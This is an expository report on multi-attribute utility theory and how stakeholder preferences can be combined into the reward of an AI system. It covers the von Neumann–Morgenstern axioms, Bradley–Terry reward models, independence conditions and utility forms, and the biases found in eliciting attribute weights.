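# Multi-attribute utility and the aggregation of stakeholder preferences in the reward of an AI system

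## Utility functions, attributes and learned rewards

Multi-attribute utility theory is a part of decision analysis that deals with choices in which several things matter at once, such as the speed and accuracy of a service. An analyst asks a person structured questions to work out how much each thing matters to them, then uses the answers to give every option a single number. Welfare economics and social choice theory deal with groups that can have only one option when their members give different options the highest number. Developers of AI systems face both problems at once, because they train a system to maximise a number, the reward, and somebody has to decide how it depends on the different things that matter and on the people they matter to.

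Whether the older theory can supply the reward depends first on what a utility number measures.

### Preferences over lotteries

A utility function represents one person's preferences with numbers. The simplest kind records only the order of the options. Suppose a person can compare any two options (completeness) and, whenever they consider B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, they also consider C at least as good as A (transitivity). Then we can assign numbers to any finite list of options so that better options get higher numbers and equally good options get the same number. Many sets of numbers work because only their order matters, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 1000 carry the same information.

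Numbers that only rank outcomes are not enough to choose between options whose outcomes are uncertain, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. One gamble gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But the 5 only marks its outcome as the best of the four, so replacing it with a 10 would represent the same preferences. The second gamble would then average 5 and look better.

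The solution is to ask about lotteries, which are options that yield one of several outcomes with stated probabilities. In an example again taken from the encyclopedia, a person likes Amsterdam least as a holiday destination, Bangkok more and Cardiff most. The person chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the questioner varies the chance of Cardiff until the person has no preference. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, or 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. This equals the lottery's expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities: 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1.

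The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok comes out at 4, still three quarters of the way up. These new numbers are the old ones multiplied by 4 with 1 added, and they describe the same person equally well. In general, if u represents someone's preferences over lotteries, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does, if people are still assumed to rank lotteries by expected utility. Celsius and Fahrenheit similarly differ in their zero and in the size of a degree, and both are correct. The ratio of two differences stays the same when the scale changes, so the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on either scale. The claim that Cardiff is five times as good as Amsterdam holds only on the second scale, because on the first Amsterdam is at 0 and the ratio is undefined.

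All this assumes that people judge lotteries by their expected utility. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions a person's preferences must meet for this to hold, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Completeness and transitivity must extend to lotteries, and preferences must meet two further conditions. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that if B is at least as good as A, then mixing each with the same chance of the same third option leaves B's mixture at least as good as A's. The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if the person's choices maximise the expected value of some utility function, and that this function is unique up to the choice of a and b.

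The proof constructs the utility function from gambles between the best and worst outcomes. For every outcome in between, continuity guarantees a probability p at which the person is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble with chance p of the best and 1 − p of the worst. This p is the outcome's utility. Independence allows each outcome in a lottery to be replaced with its matching gamble, which reduces the lottery to a single gamble between best and worst. The chance of the best in that gamble is the average of the p's, so a person who prefers a bigger chance of the best ranks lotteries by average p. The only arbitrary steps are assigning 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst, so only the scale's zero and unit remain open.

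Real people's preferences do not always satisfy the axioms. The best-known counterexample comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In the encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of a hundred tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket, while the other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the certain $2,400. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, and here many of the same people choose the option that can pay $2,500. This combination violates independence, because the two choices differ only in what tickets 35 to 100 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same under both options. No utility function of von Neumann and Morgenstern's kind can represent a person who chooses this way. Some people also doubt continuity, because it implies that a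 person would accept some small chance of death for $10. The encyclopedia's reply is that people take such a risk when they cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. The theorem therefore gives an exact meaning to "this person's utility function" only if the person's preferences satisfy the axioms.

It also leaves out who gains more from an outcome, because preferences alone do not show this. Two people may both rank Cardiff over Bangkok over Amsterdam, and both settle on 3/4, even though one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other considers it the least bad of three poor options.

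### Attributes and stakeholders

In the holiday example each outcome is a single lump. An analyst who wants to know why someone prefers Cardiff, or who has to evaluate thousands of outcomes, breaks them into attributes. An attribute is one measurable respect in which outcomes differ. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, work with attributes of a whole transplant system, among them deaths on the waiting list, patients' results after surgery, geographic ease and equity. They give each person a utility function of the plainest form, a weighted sum

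u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d,

where each x is the level of one attribute and each w is that attribute's weight. This form is legitimate only under conditions on the person's preferences, but it is the usual starting point, and Zilberstein and colleagues describe it as the canonical one for preferences over several attributes.

Two cautions about weights follow from the scale freedom described above. First, multiplying all of a person's weights by the same positive number does not change the order of the options. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore scale every participant's weights to add up to 1, a convention that carries no information about how much that participant cares. Second, a weight has meaning only relative to a stated range. If waiting time runs from ten minutes at best to four hours at worst, the weight on speed expresses the value of going from four hours to ten minutes.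 If the worst case were thirty minutes, the same person with the same preferences would need a much smaller weight. "Speed matters more to me than accuracy" is not yet a statement about weights, because it does not specify either range.

A stakeholder is a person or group whose preferences the system's objective should take into account. Someone must decide who qualifies, on political or ethical grounds, before utility theory can be applied.

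### Rewards and reward models

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to get higher rewards in future. The rule by which it picks its actions is its policy. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. The reward is sometimes easy to write down, as when a game has a score or a program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem. For most open-ended behaviour nobody can write the formula, but Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at spelling out what makes it acceptable. So developers collect people's judgments of actual outputs and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which output people will prefer. Its predictions then serve as the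 reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The usual data are pairs. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt, A and B, and mark the one they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, assumes that each response has a hidden score r and that

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give A an even chance of winning, a one-point lead gives it a chance of about 73%, and a three-point lead about 95%. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into one number, and training adjusts it until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))), which shrinks as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Developers then freeze the reward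 model and use it to train the policy, which is also a language model. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A second term in the objective penalizes the policy for moving away from the model it started as, because the reward model only approximates people's judgment and a policy that strays too far can find responses that score well but have little merit.

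As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, the formula is economists' binary logit model of choice, and training the reward model is maximum-likelihood estimation of it. But r is not quite a utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. Its zero is arbitrary, as before, because only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Doubling every score, however, changes the 73% to 88%, which is a different prediction about what annotators will do. The unit of r thus comes from how consistently people choose, whereas the unit of a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility comes from two outcomes that the analyst picked as markers. So if nearly all annotators prefer a response without spelling mistakes to the same response with one, the gap in r is large, even if none of them cares much.

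The literature still appeals to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that in theory the theorem allows a designer to represent preferences by a single number, then lists reasons why it may not apply. Measured preferences may become intransitive as the situation grows more complex, they shift with how a screen displays the options, and they change over time. At best, in Lambert's words, the exercise "compresses a multi-dimensional reward landscape into a single scalar function." One might add that annotators in the standard set-up compare finished responses and never face a lottery, so the data do not contain the choices between lotteries needed to construct the theorem's utility scale.

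Lambert also describes RLHF as only one of several stages in how companies now train language models, alongside fine-tuning on example responses and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can verify the result. When a proof checker or a test suite supplies the reward, nobody's preferences need combining, at least once people have agreed on the task. The problem of combining preferences arises when the reward has to come from what people want.

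### From several people to one reward

A designer who follows the classical theory literally first finds each stakeholder's utility function by measuring how that stakeholder weighs the attributes. The designer then combines the stakeholders' utilities into one group utility, for instance by adding them or by multiplying the stakeholders' gains, and trains the system to maximise it. Zilberstein and colleagues do this explicitly. Each participant answers about forty questions, and a computer infers each person's weights. The researchers then merge these weights into a single function and search for the transplant policy that scores best on it.

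Ordinary RLHF also arrives at one function, but without separating the steps. It pools the choices of many annotators and fits one score to all of them. If annotators differ only through inattention or chance, this estimates a single right score from noisy data. Halpern and colleagues argue that when people really disagree, the same calculation aggregates their preferences, because it has to settle on some trade-off between their values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* likewise warns that a reward model can behave like a hidden social welfare function, a rule that ranks outcomes for a whole group. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) adopts the view that the reward should be the sum of the users' utilities. It adds in a footnote that its utilities concern definite outcomes, while the theorem behind the sum concerns lotteries. This difference matters because the lotteries are what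 gave the utility numbers their meaning.

An invented example illustrates the two steps. A clinic wants an AI system to triage its patients by deciding how urgently each needs to see a doctor. The clinic scores three available policies from 0 to 1 on speed and on accuracy, where 0 is the worst level under consideration and 1 is the best. The two stakeholders are the patients and the managers, and for simplicity everyone within a group has the same preferences. Patients give speed a weight of 0.2 and accuracy 0.8, while managers give speed 0.9 and accuracy 0.1.

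| Policy | Speed | Accuracy | Patients' utility | Managers' utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Careful | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each utility is a weighted sum. For patients, the utility of Balanced is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. Patients rank Careful first, then Balanced, then Fast, and managers rank them in the reverse order.

Because these are utilities over lotteries, each entry also describes a choice that the stakeholder would make. A perfect policy, with a score of 1 on both attributes, would have utility 1 for both groups because each set of weights adds up to 1. A hopeless policy, with a score of 0 on both, would have utility 0. The patients' 0.2 for Fast means they would be indifferent between Fast and a gamble with a 20% chance of the perfect policy and an 80% chance of the hopeless one. Managers would be indifferent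 if the chance of the perfect policy were 90%. Both groups regard Balanced as exactly as good as a coin toss between Fast and Careful.

The patients' utilities for Fast and Careful differ by 0.6, and the managers' differ by 0.8. If we divided all the managers' utilities by ten, from 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 to 0.09, 0.01 and 0.05, they would describe the same preferences, but the difference would be 0.08. So the managers' larger difference doesn't show that they have more at stake.

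## When a utility function can be split into attributes

In the clinic table, each group's utility is a weighted sum of speed and accuracy. This assumption about what the groups want may be wrong. For instance, a doctor might think that quick triage is worth very little when the decisions are poor. In the 1960s and 1970s, Peter Fishburn, Ralph Keeney, Howard Raiffa and others worked out which preferences a sum can represent, which need another formula, and what an analyst should ask to tell them apart.

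### Why some structure is necessary

In principle, an analyst can assess the utility of each outcome directly, without a formula that combines attributes. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, points out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern gambles between the best and worst outcomes work the same way however many attributes an outcome has. This is practical for a handful of outcomes, but six attributes with five levels each make 15,625 combinations, and each would need its own question. The questions are also hard to answer when outcomes differ in many attributes. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, give the example of desktop computers, which are easy to compare if they differ only in brand but hard to compare if they differ in processor, disk, screen, memory and price all at once.

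Choosing questions more cleverly doesn't solve the problem if the analyst knows only that the person's utility is monotone, meaning that more of a good attribute never makes an outcome worse. Zilberstein and colleagues prove this by taking an even number d of attributes and listing the outcomes in which half the attributes are at one high level and the other half are at zero. There are 20 such outcomes when d is 6, 184,756 when d is 20 and about 138 billion when d is 40. A person could give utility 1 to some of these outcomes and 0 to the others. No outcome on the list is at least as good as another on every attribute, so any selection is consistent with monotonicity, and the analyst can't infer the utility of one outcome from that of another. Even writing down this person's utility function takes a yes or a no for every outcome on the list.

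The theorem concerns procedures for finding an outcome that maximizes the sum of two such people's utilities. If a procedure succeeds at least two thirds of the time whatever the two people want, the number of bits it must exchange in the worst case grows exponentially with d. The sum reaches 2 only at an outcome both people selected, and computer scientists had already proved that the communication needed to check two lists for a common entry grows in proportion to the number of possible entries. A comparison question with three possible answers yields at most 1.6 bits, so the number of questions needed also grows exponentially.

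Nobody's preferences look like this, and the theorem requires an exact optimum, so real people's utilities may still be practical to learn. But the theorem does show that an analyst has to assume something beyond monotonicity. Zilberstein and colleagues assume a weighted sum, and the number of questions their method needs then grows only a little faster than the square of d. The independence conditions are weaker assumptions, and an analyst can check them by asking questions.

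### Three conditions and the questions that test them

Preferential independence concerns trade-offs between sure outcomes, those with probability 1. *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) defines it for pairs of attributes. Two attributes are preferentially independent of the rest if a person's ranking of outcomes that differ only in those two stays the same whatever the levels of the others. Suppose the clinic also scored its policies on privacy. The analyst would ask a patient how much accuracy they would give up for a fixed gain in speed when privacy is at its worst, then ask again with privacy at its best. If the answers differ, accuracy and speed are not preferentially independent of privacy.

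Keeney describes a failed attempt to split an attribute at Woodward-Clyde Consultants, a group of engineering firms whose planning committee wanted to quantify its objectives. The committee at one point planned to split pay rises into three attributes, one for senior principals, one for junior principals and associates, and one for candidates for associate. But how much retained earnings it seemed reasonable to give up for the candidates' rises depended on the other two groups' rises, because fairness between the groups mattered. The committee went back to a single pay attribute. It also dropped one attribute as redundant and merged two that both concerned the retirement plan, which cut the list from twelve to ten.

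If there are at least three attributes, every pair passes, and some further technical conditions hold, then some sum of one-attribute functions ranks all sure outcomes correctly. The average of that sum may still rank lotteries wrongly. Suppose a person's utility is x·y, where x and y are the levels of two attributes. The sum log x + log y ranks sure outcomes in the same order. A coin toss between (3, 3) and (1, 1) has an average utility of 5, and one between (3, 1) and (1, 3) has an average of 3, yet the average of the logarithmic sum is the same for both. This matters for a reward because a policy's outputs vary at random and training raises their average reward.

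Utility independence therefore extends the idea to gambles. An attribute is utility independent of the others if a person's preferences between lotteries over that attribute alone do not depend on the levels of the others. Abdellaoui and Gonzales suggest a simple test, in which an analyst fixes accuracy at a stated level and asks which speed for certain would be exactly as good as a coin toss between the best and the worst speed. The analyst then repeats the question at two other, evenly spaced levels of accuracy. If the three answers agree, within reasonable error, speed is utility independent of accuracy. At Woodward-Clyde, the executive Keshavan Nair was indifferent between retained earnings of 2% of fees for certain and a coin toss between 0% and 8%. If retained earnings are utility independent of the firm's other nine attributes, he would still say 2% if those attributes were all much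 better or all much worse.

The condition can hold for one attribute but not the other, or fail for both. Tamura (1986), in *Multiobjective Decision Making*, argues that it fails for a clean environment and consumption. People who consume a lot accept some pollution in exchange, and mind it strongly only as the environment nears its worst state. People who consume little mind each step of deterioration equally. They would therefore consider a coin toss between the cleanest and the dirtiest environment as good as a guaranteed midpoint, while people who consume a lot would accept a guaranteed environment dirtier than the midpoint instead of the toss. Tamura bases these preferences on reasoning rather than measurement, but the pattern is plausible.

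A weighted sum requires additive independence, the strongest of the conditions. To test for it, an analyst offers a person a choice between two coin tosses. The matched toss yields either the best level of both attributes or the worst level of both, while the crossed toss yields either the best speed with the worst accuracy or the reverse. Each toss gives a 50% chance of the best speed and a 50% chance of the best accuracy, so they differ only in which levels occur together. Under additive independence, the person is indifferent between these tosses and between any other such pair built from two levels of each attribute. In the clinic, the matched toss is between the perfect and the hopeless policy, and the crossed toss is between Fast and Careful. Patients and managers both value each toss at 0.5, as additive utilities require.

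### From the conditions to the formulas

If each of two attributes is utility independent of the other, very little freedom remains in the utility function. Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, gives the proof. Write 0 for the worst level of either attribute, and set u(0, 0) = 0. Preferences over gambles on x are the same at every level of y, so the utility functions for x at two different levels of y can differ only in their zero and their unit. Hence

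u(x, y) = a(y)·u(x, 0) + u(0, y)

for some positive a(y). By the same argument with the attributes swapped,

u(x, y) = b(x)·u(0, y) + u(x, 0).

Setting the right-hand sides equal and rearranging gives

(a(y) − 1)/u(0, y) = (b(x) − 1)/u(x, 0).

The left side does not involve x and the right side does not involve y, so both must equal some constant k. Then a(y) = 1 + k·u(0, y), and substituting this into the formula for u gives

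u(x, y) = u(x, 0) + u(0, y) + k·u(x, 0)·u(0, y).

It is convenient to put each attribute on its own scale from 0 to 1. Let u₁ and u₂ be the one-attribute utilities on those scales, let k₁ be the utility of the best x with the worst y, and let k₂ be the utility of the worst x with the best y. The formula becomes

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k·k₁k₂·u₁u₂,

and because the best outcome has utility 1, k₁ + k₂ + k·k₁k₂ = 1. When k is not zero, this is the same as 1 + ku = (1 + k·k₁u₁)(1 + k·k₂u₂). When k is zero, it is the weighted sum, and k₁ and k₂ are the attribute weights. For someone who already satisfies utility independence in both directions, indifference between a single pair of matched and crossed tosses is enough to show that k is zero.

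With more than two attributes, three forms are in common use.

| Form | Formula | Condition that guarantees it | Constants to elicit for n attributes | For n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | u = sum of kᵢuᵢ | Additive independence | n − 1 | 9 |
| Multiplicative | 1 + ku = product of (1 + k·kᵢuᵢ) | Every group of attributes is utility independent of the rest | n | 10 |
| Multilinear | One term for each attribute and for each combination of attributes, each with its own constant | Each single attribute is utility independent of the rest | 2ⁿ − 2 | 1,022 |

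The additive form has n weights, but they add up to 1, so the last follows from the others. In the multiplicative form the kᵢ can add up to anything, and they determine k through the equation 1 + k = ∏(1 + k·kᵢ). For the multilinear form the analyst needs the utility of every outcome that has each attribute at its best or worst level. There are 2ⁿ such utilities, and the scale already fixes two of them at 0 and 1. All three forms also require the n one-attribute utility functions.

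The jump from 10 to 1,022 explains why, as Abdellaoui and Gonzales report, Keeney and Raiffa advised analysts with four or more attributes to consider only the additive and multiplicative forms. Establishing that one of these two applies takes little work, because Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) requires only as many assumptions as there are attributes. In the version Keeney used at Woodward-Clyde, the analyst picks one attribute, checks that each pair containing it is preferentially independent of the rest, and then checks that the attribute itself is utility independent of the rest. Each question involves only a trade-off between two attributes or a gamble on one. Later, this report uses the same formulas with people in place of attributes.

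### Complements and substitutes

Let the doctor at the clinic satisfy utility independence in both directions but not additive independence. The doctor considers Fast as good as a 20% chance of the perfect policy and an 80% chance of the hopeless one, and would need a 30% chance to give up Careful. So k₁ = 0.2 for speed, k₂ = 0.3 for accuracy, and

k = (1 − 0.2 − 0.3)/(0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 8.33.

Suppose also that the middling speed and accuracy of Balanced each have a one-attribute utility of 0.5. Then the utility of Balanced is

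0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 8.33 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.375,

which is above both Careful at 0.3 and Fast at 0.2.

No weighted sum of the same one-attribute utilities can produce this ranking. If speed has weight w and accuracy 1 − w, then Fast scores w, Careful scores 1 − w, and Balanced scores 0.5. Balanced's score is the average of the other two, so it can never exceed both. A system trained to maximise the sum would therefore choose Fast or Careful over Balanced, the doctor's first choice, except when w is 0.5 and all three policies tie.

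An additive utility function can also produce a preference for compromise. If most of the benefit of speed came from the first half of the range, u₁ at middling speed might be 0.8, and a plain sum could then rank Balanced first. But the coin tosses rule out an additive function for our doctor, who values the matched toss at 0.5 and the crossed toss at 0.25. Someone with an additive utility function values the two tosses equally, however curved the one-attribute functions are.

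The doctor's k is positive, which makes speed and accuracy complements, meaning each is worth more when the other is good. Going from the worst speed to the best adds 0.2 if accuracy is at its worst and 0.7 if accuracy is at its best. Attributes are complements whenever k₁ + k₂ is less than 1. If k₁ + k₂ is more than 1, k lies between −1 and 0 and the attributes are substitutes, as two safeguards against the same accident might be. If either safeguard alone has utility 0.8, adding the other brings only 0.2.

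Nair's preferences were of this kind. He was indifferent between a firm with retained earnings at their best and everything else at its worst, and a gamble with a 67% chance of everything at its best and a 33% chance of everything at its worst. This set the constant for retained earnings at 0.67, and trade-off questions fixed the other nine in proportion. The ten constants summed to 4.505, whereas an additive function requires a sum of 1, and k was close to −1. Keeney calls this a high level of complementarity, but under the convention that Abdellaoui and Gonzales follow, it is substitutability. The committee's explanation also fits substitutability, since they said that with high retained earnings, good management could take care of the rest. The numbers also depended on the period, as Nair's 67% was 75% when the levels described a single year instead of a three-year average, which makes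 sense if a firm can repair one bad year in the next.

At the other extreme, attributes can be such strong complements that one is worthless without the other. *Multi-Attribute Decision-Making in Individual and Social Choice* (Bossert and Peters, 1998) derives a plain product of one-attribute utilities from a form of utility independence plus a condition on worst levels. The condition is roughly that if any attribute is at its worst level, the whole outcome is as bad as possible, however good the other attributes are. In the two-attribute case, k₁ and k₂ would both be 0.

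### Helpful answers that are false or harmful

An analyst can ask people the same questions about a language model's answers. Suppose raters score each answer on truth and on helpfulness, where helpfulness means how fully and usably the answer meets the request when taken at face value. A matched toss yields either a helpful true answer or a useless false one. A crossed toss yields either a helpful-looking false answer or a true but useless one, such as "I don't know." Anyone who intends to act on the answer has a good reason to prefer the matched toss, because the crossed toss risks a convincing falsehood, which can do much more damage than a useless one. If they do prefer it, additive independence fails, and no weighted sum of helpfulness and truth represents their preferences.

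How badly independence fails depends on how much helpfulness is worth in a false answer. Helpfulness may keep part of its value, as when a long and mostly sound explanation contains one mistake, and the multiplicative form with a positive k can handle that. It may lose all its value, as when someone asks for a telephone number and gets the wrong one. The person is then indifferent between all gambles on helpfulness when the answer is false, but not when it is true, so helpfulness is not utility independent of truth. Helpfulness may also make an answer worse. Clear, practical instructions are worse than muddled ones if they give the wrong dose of a drug, or if they are true but help someone make a poison. In these cases the ranking of sure outcomes reverses, so even preferential independence fails.

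In the telephone number example, suppose a person gives a helpful true answer utility 1, "I don't know" 0.3, and any false answer 0. A plain product of helpfulness and truth wrongly gives "I don't know" 0, the same as a false answer. The person wants the model to answer whenever its chance of being right is above 30%, and a weighted sum with 0.59 on truth and 0.41 on helpfulness produces almost exactly that threshold. But the sum also scores a convincing wrong number 0.41 higher than an obviously useless one, although both are worth 0 to the person. Any positive weight on helpfulness rewards a system for making its errors more convincing, but a weight of zero removes the reward for being helpful when it is right.

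One remedy is to choose different attributes. Abbas distinguishes attributes that people value directly from those that matter only through something else, as the maintenance cost of a house matters only as part of its total cost. A confident tone is of the second kind, since it is welcome in a correct answer and harmful in a wrong one. A designer could replace face-value helpfulness and truth with the benefit a user gets from an answer and the damage it does, and these might come much closer to additive independence. But raters must then work out for themselves how truth and helpfulness interact, and splitting the utility function was meant to avoid that work. The planners at Woodward-Clyde accepted the same drawback when they merged the pay attributes and left the committee to keep fairness in mind.

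Another option is to keep the sum but limit its range. At Woodward-Clyde, Nair accepted the independence conditions only for the stated ranges of the ten attributes. A sum may be a good approximation among answers that are all harmless and largely true. Keeney's *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (1971) already discusses using these formulas as approximations. Zilberstein and colleagues check their weighted sum for heart transplants against further choices by the same participants. However, a trained system can learn to produce answers outside the range that anyone checked.

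A designer can also use a richer formula. Under Tamura's proposal, convex dependence, the designer measures the utility curve for one attribute at a few levels of the other and interpolates between them. If truth is all or nothing, the designer measures one curve for helpfulness in true answers and another for helpfulness in false ones, and the second can be flat or slope downwards. This takes a modest amount of extra questioning with two attributes, but with ten there are more than a thousand possible interactions.

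Some designers multiply rewards when training language models, and they face one further condition. According to *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* (1975), if a utility function of one of these forms has no upper or lower limit, then either it is additive or preferences over some attribute reverse. In the multiplicative form, if u₁ can fall without limit and k is positive, the factor 1 + k·k₁u₁ eventually turns negative, after which improving the other attribute lowers the total. Scores from a Bradley–Terry reward model have no limits and an arbitrary zero. If two of these scores are multiplied without adjustment, an answer that scores −2 and −3 gets 6, while an answer that scores 2 on both gets only 4. The designer therefore has to decide the worst level of each attribute first and set that level at zero or above.

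## Eliciting utilities and attribute weights, and the errors found

An additive utility function needs a weight and a one-attribute utility function, or curve, for each attribute. Few people can state either directly, so decision analysts ask simpler questions and calculate the curves and weights from the answers. Since the 1970s, researchers have tested these procedures, often by asking people the same question in two forms. The two sets of answers are frequently inconsistent.

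### Curves for single attributes

Suppose waits at the clinic run from nothing to 30 minutes. An analyst can find a patient's utility curve by asking which certain wait would be as good as a coin toss between no wait and 30 minutes. The answer is the toss's certainty equivalent, like Keshavan Nair's 2% for retained earnings. If the patient says 18 minutes, that wait has a utility of 0.5, halfway between 0 for the longest wait and 1 for none. The patient's answer for a toss between no wait and 18 minutes, say 10 minutes, has a utility of 0.75, and the answer for a toss between 18 and 30 minutes, say 25 minutes, has a utility of 0.25. The analyst draws a curve through the five points, and can check it by asking whether a toss between 10 and 25 minutes is as good as a certain wait of 18 minutes, as it should be if the patient's answers are consistent.

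Midvalue splitting finds the points halfway in value without asking about gambles. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2025) describes the steps. The analyst proposes a wait, such as 15 minutes, and asks whether the patient would give up more accuracy to cut the wait from 30 minutes to 15 or from 15 minutes to nothing. If the first cut is worth more, the analyst proposes a longer wait, which makes the first cut smaller and the second larger. The analyst adjusts the wait until the two cuts are equally attractive, and that wait gets a value of 0.5. The analyst splits each half in the same way, then asks whether the step from 0.25 to 0.5 is worth as much as the step from 0.5 to 0.75. If not, the patient revises the halfway point.

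Midvalue splitting involves no gambles, so it produces a value function, which describes preferences among sure outcomes. If a person satisfies additive independence, their value and utility curves are the same, because one additive function describes both their trade-offs and their choices among gambles. Otherwise the curves can differ, and a designer who trains a system to maximise average reward needs the utility curve. Most elicitation experiments concern value functions, so they don't measure any extra difficulty people have with gambles.

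### Questions that produce weights

The table shows five ways to elicit weights, with answers from a clinic patient whose weights are 0.2 on speed and 0.8 on accuracy. We assume that accuracy, the share of patients triaged correctly, runs from 75% to 95%, and that both curves are straight lines. *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997) describes all five methods and tests them against each other.

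| Method | What the analyst asks | The patient's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | How important is each attribute? | 20 for speed, 80 for accuracy |
| SMART (simple multi-attribute rating technique) | The less important attribute gets 10 points. How many should the other get? | 40 for accuracy |
| Swing weighting | Imagine both attributes at their worst. Which would you improve to its best level first? That change gets 100 points. How many should the other change get? | Accuracy first, then 25 for speed |
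| Trade-off | One policy has no wait and 75% accuracy. Another has a 30-minute wait. How accurate must it be to be equally good? | 80% |
| Analytic hierarchy process (AHP) | Which attribute is more important, and how many times more, from 1 to 9? | Accuracy, 4 times |

The first three methods only require the analyst to divide each number by the total. In the trade-off method, an accuracy of 80% is a quarter of the way from 75% to 95%, so the whole improvement in speed is worth a quarter of the whole improvement in accuracy. This again gives weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The patient never has to put a number on importance, but the question is harder to answer, and the analyst must first know the curve for accuracy.

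In the AHP, the analyst asks about every pair of attributes, which is more than the minimum needed. Suppose someone answers that accuracy is 4 times as important as speed, speed is twice as important as privacy, and accuracy is 6 times as important as privacy. These answers conflict, since the first two imply the last should be 8. The usual compromise is to take the weights from the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios. With three attributes, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of each attribute's ratios and scaling the results to add up to 1. The weights are then about 0.70, 0.19 and 0.11. If the last answer had been 8, they would have been about 0.73, 0.18 and 0.09.

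Another method uses choices instead of numbers. A program shows the patient two options at a time, and each choice rules out some weights. If w is the weight on speed, a patient who prefers Careful to Fast has a w below 0.5. The program next offers Fast against a policy with the worst speed and an accuracy score of 1/3, because someone with a w of 0.25 would be indifferent between them. This patient prefers the second policy, so w is below 0.25. A third question, with an accuracy score of 1/7, divides the remaining range at 0.125. The patient now prefers Fast, so w is between 0.125 and 0.25. Each question halves the range, and ten would fix w to within 0.001. With three attributes, the possible weights form a triangle instead of a line, and each answer cuts off a piece of it. The program searches for a question that cuts close to the middle of what is left.

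Ruling out weights after each answer is efficient, but a single wrong answer permanently excludes the true weight. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, ten answers are all right only 35% of the time. More robust programs use each answer to make some weights less probable without ruling them out.

### When the range changes

The patient's weights imply a rate of exchange between speed and accuracy. Thirty minutes are worth 0.2 and 20 percentage points of accuracy are worth 0.8, so each point of accuracy is worth 0.04, the same as six minutes. Suppose the clinic then considers policies under which people wait up to three hours. The patient's preferences have not changed, so a point of accuracy is still worth six minutes, and three hours are worth 30 points. Accuracy still varies by 20 points, so the weights must be in the ratio 30 to 20, or 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for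 accuracy.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, derive the general rule. If the range of an attribute with weight w becomes T times as long, measured in value, its new weight is

w′ = Tw/(Tw + 1 − w).

With w at 0.2 and T at 6, this is 1.2/2 = 0.6. If the clinic kept the weights 0.2 and 0.8 by mistake, three hours would be worth only 0.2, and a point of accuracy would be worth 36 minutes. A triage system trained on this reward could keep patients waiting half an hour longer than they would accept for each point of accuracy.

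Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested whether people adjust their weights in this way. They asked 24 psychology students to use SMART to weight six attributes of apartments and six of sites for a natural gas plant, and told them to take ranges into account. They then changed the range of one attribute in each problem, for instance from 0–20 break-ins a year to 0–15, and had the students assign weights again. Four students could not follow the instructions. Of the other students' 40 revised weights, only one was correct. Nineteen moved in the right direction, 16 in the wrong direction and 5 did not move.

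Most of the required changes in the first experiment were small, so carelessness could have hidden a real adjustment. The second experiment used a much simpler problem, with three cars and two attributes, fuel economy and how heavy the car was. Fuel economy ran from 10 to 30 miles per gallon and had twice the weight of the other attribute. The researchers then doubled every car's fuel economy, so that it ran from 20 to 60, and asked 34 students whether the weights should change. Fuel economy should now have four times the weight of the other attribute. Five students gave this answer, and 24 said nothing should change. The researchers told another 35 students that the weights should change and asked in which direction. Fourteen chose the wrong direction, seven chose the right one, and most of the rest gave weights that did not add up to 1.

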